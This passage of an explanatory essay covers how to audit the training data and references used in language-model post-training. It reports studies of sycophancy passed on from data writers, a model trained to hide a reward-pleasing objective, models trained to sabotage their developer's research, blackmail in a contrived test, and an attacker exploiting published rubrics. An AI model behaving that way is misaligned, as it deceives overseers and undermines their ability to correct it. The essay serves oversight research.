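Developers can still use whole courses of action as examples for SFT, as Shao and colleagues did with examples generated by GPT-5. Each of the 16,000 examples contains reasoning, searches and a final answer. If a question had a short known answer, they discarded examples that got it wrong. For long reports, the filters they describe checked only the format, so a well-formatted report with false claims could have remained. They asked GPT-5 to write out simulated reasoning, so an auditor shouldn't assume that this text shows how GPT-5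 reached its answers.

Training on only 5% of these examples, about 800, greatly improved the model on long reports, and using more than half of them added little. Reinforcement learning without any examples also helped, but the result was worse than when the model was first trained on that 5%.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the main reward was based on the final report, with smaller rewards for format, searching and citations, so the policy was free to choose how to research each question. It learned to use a search engine for scientific papers in 90% of its tool calls on scientific questions, and to rely much more on ordinary web pages for general ones.

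The drawback is that readers can learn little from a good report about how the agent produced it. Shao and colleagues found that their model kept improving even after long training with a tool that constantly returned errors. This result is reassuring about the training method, but an overseer who watched only the scores would not have known the tool was broken.

GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, even when a single faulty function spoils a long program. Jin and colleagues use their lists of failed requirements to weight lines differently. When an application scores below its group's average, the lines that probably caused a failure count three times as much in the update as ordinary lines, and closely related lines count 1.5 times as much. When an application scores above average, the suspect lines keep their normal weight and the rest count 1.2 times as much, so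 that training doesn't give extra reinforcement to a mistake in an otherwise good program. An auditor can see which lines the system marked as suspect and check whether they were at fault, without needing a reference program.

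## What an audit of a reference set can find and what it costs

Reading a reference set takes far longer than generating one. A set of 10,000 references of 300 words each has 3 million words. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to read it without checking any facts. Auditors therefore have to choose what to read, and some of the most useful information is outside the references.

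### Who wrote the references

The easiest step is to record which person or model wrote each reference, under what instructions, and who has changed it since. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a record can reveal. The paper studies OLMo 3, an open model that its developers trained with DPO on about 260,000 pairs of answers. In nearly half of the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer. When a user pushed back on a correct answer, OLMo 3 abandoned it 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

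Reading the pairs would not have revealed the problem. A search for conversations in which the user corrects a fact found only 11, and the assistant didn't give up a correct answer in any of them. The problem was visible in the writers' own behaviour, since the large Qwen model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the original Qwen pairs lowered the trained model's rate to 0.6%.

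An auditor could measure those rates by questioning the two writers, without opening the dataset. The lesson applies less directly to a reference set, because it has no rejected answers and SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase. Writers can still pass on traits through SFT. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an Alignment Forum post, examines a Gemini model that had been through SFT only. It attributes two of the model's odd traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that wrote the training answers.

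### What a sample can rule out

Suppose an auditor reads n references chosen at random and finds no fault. The highest fault rate p that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

An auditor who reads 300 references, which takes six hours, and finds no faults can rule out fault rates above about 1%. In a set of 10,000, a 1% rate would still mean 100 faulty references. To be equally confident that there are fewer than ten, the auditor would have to read about 2,600 without finding a fault, which would take 52 hours. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every fault. An auditor who catches only half can rule out only rates above about 2% after reading 300.

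Random samples work worst when the faults are concentrated in a rare category, like the twelve wrong verdicts among Yue and Vance's 750 questions. A 10% sample misses all twelve about 28% of the time (0.9¹² = 0.28). About 38% of the time it contains exactly one, which looks like an isolated slip. The auditor sees two or more, and might suspect a pattern, only about a third of the time.

Sorting the prompts by topic first makes better use of the same reading time. Suppose a program divides the 750 questions into 37 topics, and the auditor reads two from each. If all twelve faults are in one group of 17 questions, the probability of missing them all is 5/17 × 4/16, or about 7%. Much of this advantage would disappear if the program didn't give the rare topic its own group, and instead put questions about the capitals of former states in with those about the capitals of present-day countries.

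### Searching the rest

A language model can read the references that people don't and flag those that seem faulty. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 references are faulty, and the model recognises 90% of the faults but also flags 5% of the good references. It flags about 540, which a person can read in 11 hours. Only one in twelve of these is faulty, so a person still has to judge them, but together the model and the person find 45 of the 50 faults in about a twentieth of the time a full reading takes.

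Searches work best for faults that somebody has thought of, but grouping the data can also reveal faults that nobody expected. In *Predictive data debugging*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes how it looked for surprises in Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3. If each answer had 300 words, one person would need 10,400 hours, or about five working years, to read all the pairs. Ai2, the non-profit institute that develops OLMo, describes one surprise, a cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. Training had made the model more willing to write such stories, which no one would have thought to test for.

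Auditors should also check what the references in a group have in common. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces odd behaviour to blocks of training data that are unbalanced or leave too much unspecified. In one example, GPT-5.1 contradicts a user who has stated a true fact. The model seems to react to some feature of the prompt, whether or not the statement is true. A reference set could easily teach this behaviour. If every reference that replies to a plain statement corrects a mistake in it, each one may be accurate, but the policy has no example of agreeing with a correct statement. An auditor who reads ten such references together is more likely to notice the pattern than one who reads them days apart.

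### Tracing a behaviour back to examples

An audit can also start from a trained model that does something unwanted and look for the examples responsible. This is called training data attribution. The classic tool is the influence function:

influence of example z = −∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here φ is a measure of the behaviour, and L(z) is the model's loss on the example. Each ∇ (gradient) lists how a quantity changes with each weight in the model, and H describes the curvature of the loss. The result estimates how much φ would rise if the example counted slightly more in training.

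In a model with two weights, if we ignore H and ∇φ is (2, 0), an example with a gradient of (−0.5, 3) has an influence of 1, and an example with a gradient of (0, −5) has an influence of 0. The second example's gradient is larger, but it changes only the weight that has no effect on the behaviour.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues compared influence functions with faster methods in *Concept Influence* (2026). The fastest method takes a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as malice, and measures how far each example's activations point that way. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with this method and 1,161 seconds with influence functions. At these rates, scoring 10,000 references would take about ten minutes with this method and more than three hours with influence functions, which also need time to estimate the curvature.

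Both approaches worked on planted faults. The researchers made training sets in which half the examples contained bad medical advice, insecure code or other problems. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining made the model substantially less malicious. The fast method sometimes failed when the planted faults were arithmetic mistakes, which don't resemble malice. On a real collection of conversations, training on the 5% of examples that the fast method ranked safest gave the same conversation benchmark score as training on all of them. The harmfulness score was 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3 for the full collection.

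Attribution has done much worse on behaviours that nobody planted. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, another Alignment Forum post, reports trying language model raters, activation methods and gradient methods on ordinary training data. For most behaviours, none of them beat removing examples at random. For example, fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained wording that tells users their feelings are valid, but removing the 10% of documents that the methods selected did not make the model say this any less.

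Blank and colleagues got a similar result with OLMo 3. They used a method from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that had worked on other behaviours, but removing up to 60,000 pairs had little effect on how often the model gave in to users. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering.

Tracing faults to their data has also worked outside the laboratory. *Where do LLM values come from* mentions that Anthropic traced to particular datasets a fault in which Claude made up details that came from fictional stories about misaligned AI. Like a planted fault, this one had an identifiable source. When a habit appears in everything a writer produced, no small group of references is responsible for it, so replacing the writer makes more sense than deleting examples.

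Even the training stage that caused a fault can be hard to identify. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, including OLMo 3. Across three benchmarks, the models were at least 92% as sycophantic after SFT as they were after preference training. Under pressure, OLMo 3 abandoned 60.5% of its correct answers after SFT and 63.8% after DPO. Blank and colleagues, however, found a rise from 12% to 32% between the same stages.

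The first result would lead an auditor to look mainly at the SFT data, and the second would lead them to the preference pairs. The two teams used different questions and different kinds of pressure, and a test on which a model already gives in 60% of the time may leave less room for later training to show an effect. On another of Yang and colleagues' benchmarks, which measures agreement with users' opinions, the largest rise after SFT came in the RLVR stage, from 81.8% to 93.5%. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) adds that only parts of preference data contain pressure to agree, often where agreement is appropriate.

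*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could exploit such disagreements by choosing the attribution method that supports a convenient claim. Auditors can guard against this by naming their method and their test of the behaviour before they see any results.

### Tracing in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on its own answers, so an auditor has to trace the behaviour to an answer and then trace that answer's reward to a reference. The second step is only a lookup if the log is complete and the scoring rule is readable. The first step is much harder, as Nautiyal (2026) found in an experiment where the cause was known (*Which Rollout Taught It That?*).

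Nautiyal taught a small Qwen model to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A few SFT examples introduced the behaviour, and GRPO then strengthened it by giving a bonus to some early answers that contained "QZXBT". In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the answers that received the bonus and retraining lowered the rate of the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of random answers made no difference, so the bonus answers were a cause of the behaviour that a good method should find.

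The established methods picked out the training steps with bonus answers at more than four times the rate of chance, but so did a control that ranked steps only by the size of their gradients. In the two-weight example, this control would put the irrelevant example first. It succeeded here because under GRPO a model learns nothing from a group of answers with equal scores, and the bonus made scores unequal. The methods had therefore identified the steps in which the model learned something, but not which answers caused the habit.

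Scoring individual answers gave unstable results. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, one method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three training runs with identical settings. With a fresh set of answers from the second model, the method's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Nautiyal needed fresh answers because the training logs contained only hashes (short codes computed from the text). Developers who expect an audit should log the full text. The gradients of the individual "QZXBT" tokens were more promising, since they pointed in the expected direction in all three runs.

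An LLM judge can supply the measure φ when a behaviour is easier to recognise than to define. With *Bergson* (2026), a software library for attribution, auditors can sample several answers, have the judge score how strongly each shows the behaviour, and trace those scores back through a GRPO calculation. The judge's errors carry over into the audit.

### Correcting and retraining

An auditor who finds a fault can delete the reference, rewrite it or change how the policy trains on it. Bhalla and colleagues tested several corrections by planting traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the training answers. For broad traits, removing the tokens that expressed them was less reliable than the other methods. One of those methods, inoculation prompting, trains the model with an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then drops the instruction after training. The model can then learn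 to show the trait in response to the instruction rather than as a general habit.

Only retraining shows whether any correction worked, and one new run isn't enough. In Nautiyal's three runs with identical settings, the final model showed the planted behaviour in 100%, 40% and 70% of tests, so a drop from 100% to 40% after a correction might be due to chance. At the 122 seconds per step that Jiang and colleagues report, a run of 1,000 steps takes 34 hours. Three runs with the correction and three without it take about 200 hours of computing, as long as a person would take to read the whole set.

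### Auditors with and without the training data

In the best-known test of auditors, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models favour, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all discovered the objective, while the fourth team, which could only question the model, did not.

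The game can't show how much the training data contributed, because the successful teams had the weights too. Four teams is also a very small sample. Even if access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the single team to fail would be the one without it.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that played the same game. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, and a system that combined many agents' findings solved it 42% of the time. The key tools were searching the training data by meaning and examining the model's internals. The developers had also used this game while building the agents, so the agents may succeed less often in other cases.

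*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) offers a more direct comparison. An AI auditor had to distinguish eight models fine-tuned for harmful purposes from five harmless models. The researchers varied the auditor's tools and ran 20 audits of each model with each set. The table shows the share of harmful models the auditor caught when false alarms were limited to 1% or 5% of audits of harmless models.

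| What the auditor could use | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard safety benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and a benchmark adapted to the data | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with summaries of all the data | 4.2% | 59.5% |
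| The same, with the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Reading the data was far more useful than questioning the models, and the auditor also used the data to choose which questions to ask. The figures at a 1% false-alarm rate are fragile, because that rate allows only one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models. This probably explains the drop to 4.2% in the sixth row. Attackers had designed these datasets to pass inspection by someone reading each example, which makes the test harder than an audit of an honest developer's references.

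Auditors can also fail to use evidence that is in front of them, and a readable reference set can't prevent this. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator 56 models with hidden behaviours but no access to their training data. It identified 35.5% of the behaviours by conversation alone and 58.0% with the best extra tool. On the hardest models, no tool helped by more than 2.1 points. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator read summaries describing this but mistook the behaviour for sycophancy.

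### Whether readable targets help people

No published experiment seems to show that people oversee training better because they can read the target, though some come close. Marks and colleagues tested people, but gave the successful teams both the data and the weights. In Egler and colleagues' experiment, the auditor that benefited from the data was a language model, as was the monitor that read instructions in Biddulph and Carroll's. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested people, but the participants were correcting accounts of their own preferences, not overseeing a training run.

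*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that people add something to automated audits. The team gave a researcher two hours to judge five models, three of which it had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An AI agent had already tested the models in thousands of conversations, but its overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three, because averaging had hidden the clearest examples. The researcher read the conversations with the most worrying scores and classified all five models correctly. This result comes from one skilled person reading records of the models' behaviour, so it supports careful reading in general more than it supports using readable training targets.

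In the missing experiment, researchers would plant the same fault in a reference set with a readable rule and in a preference model with its comparison data. They would give each target to a different group of auditors for the same amount of time, then count how many in each group find the fault and how many fix it. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the researchers would need about 42 auditors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An experiment of that size would be much larger than any auditing game so far, but smaller than many psychology experiments.

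### Who gets to look

Outsiders can do most of this work only on open models. Yang and colleagues could compare training stages because the developers of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 had published their training data, their recipes and the model after every stage. They note that the final weights alone would not have been enough. The public data was still incomplete for Tülu 3, which starts from a Llama model whose pre-training text is not public. Ai2 likewise says that publishing its preference pairs let researchers find the examples behind a rise in harmful compliance and then test corrections.

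Makers of the leading closed models publish less. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec. Both describe how the models should behave, so outsiders can judge those intentions and compare a model's answers with them. But neither document includes the training prompts, references or graders that turned its principles into rewards, so outsiders can't check the training target itself.

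The European Union's AI Act requires somewhat more. Under Annex XI, developers of general-purpose models must document, among other things, "what the model is designed to optimise for" and the main design choices and assumptions. They must also record where the data came from, how they selected them, and what methods they used to detect unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. The same information would be useful for a reference set, and the first step of an audit would provide some of it.

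The requirement is only for a description, however, so the developer doesn't have to hand over the data. The standard form in the code of practice that accompanies the Act asks for a general description of the training process. A sentence about reinforcement learning from human preferences might well be enough, although an auditor would learn almost nothing from it about which answers earn a high reward. The documentation goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, not to the public. Developers must publish a summary of the training content, but readers can't use it to check individual references.

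The Act also exempts many open models from the documentation duty, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to publish the weights and some information about the model, but not the training data. A company could therefore release a model's weights, keep its training target secret, and keep no Annex XI documentation.

### Whether a published target is easier to game

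Developers reasonably object to publishing more because people could exploit what they read. Someone who wants harmful answers could look for subjects the references don't cover. A rival could train on published rubrics and advertise high scores on them. Qin and colleagues' attacking model found its exploits by reading the rubrics.

The policy trained on the references is less of a concern, since publishing them after training can't help it. A later model could benefit if its pre-training text included the references, because it could reproduce them from memory.

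Keeping the references secret also gives only limited protection. Christian and colleagues needed no written criteria for their token searches, and an attacker could run the same searches on a published reward model. Hiding the references would therefore stop honest auditors from finding faults without preventing attackers from probing the finished model.

After training on a set of 10,000 references, a developer could publish 9,000 and hold back a random 1,000 that only independent auditors see. If a later model does much better on the public references than on the hidden ones, it has probably learned the published answers. A pass rate near 50% on the hidden references has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the check would detect a large gap between the two sets but could miss a small one.
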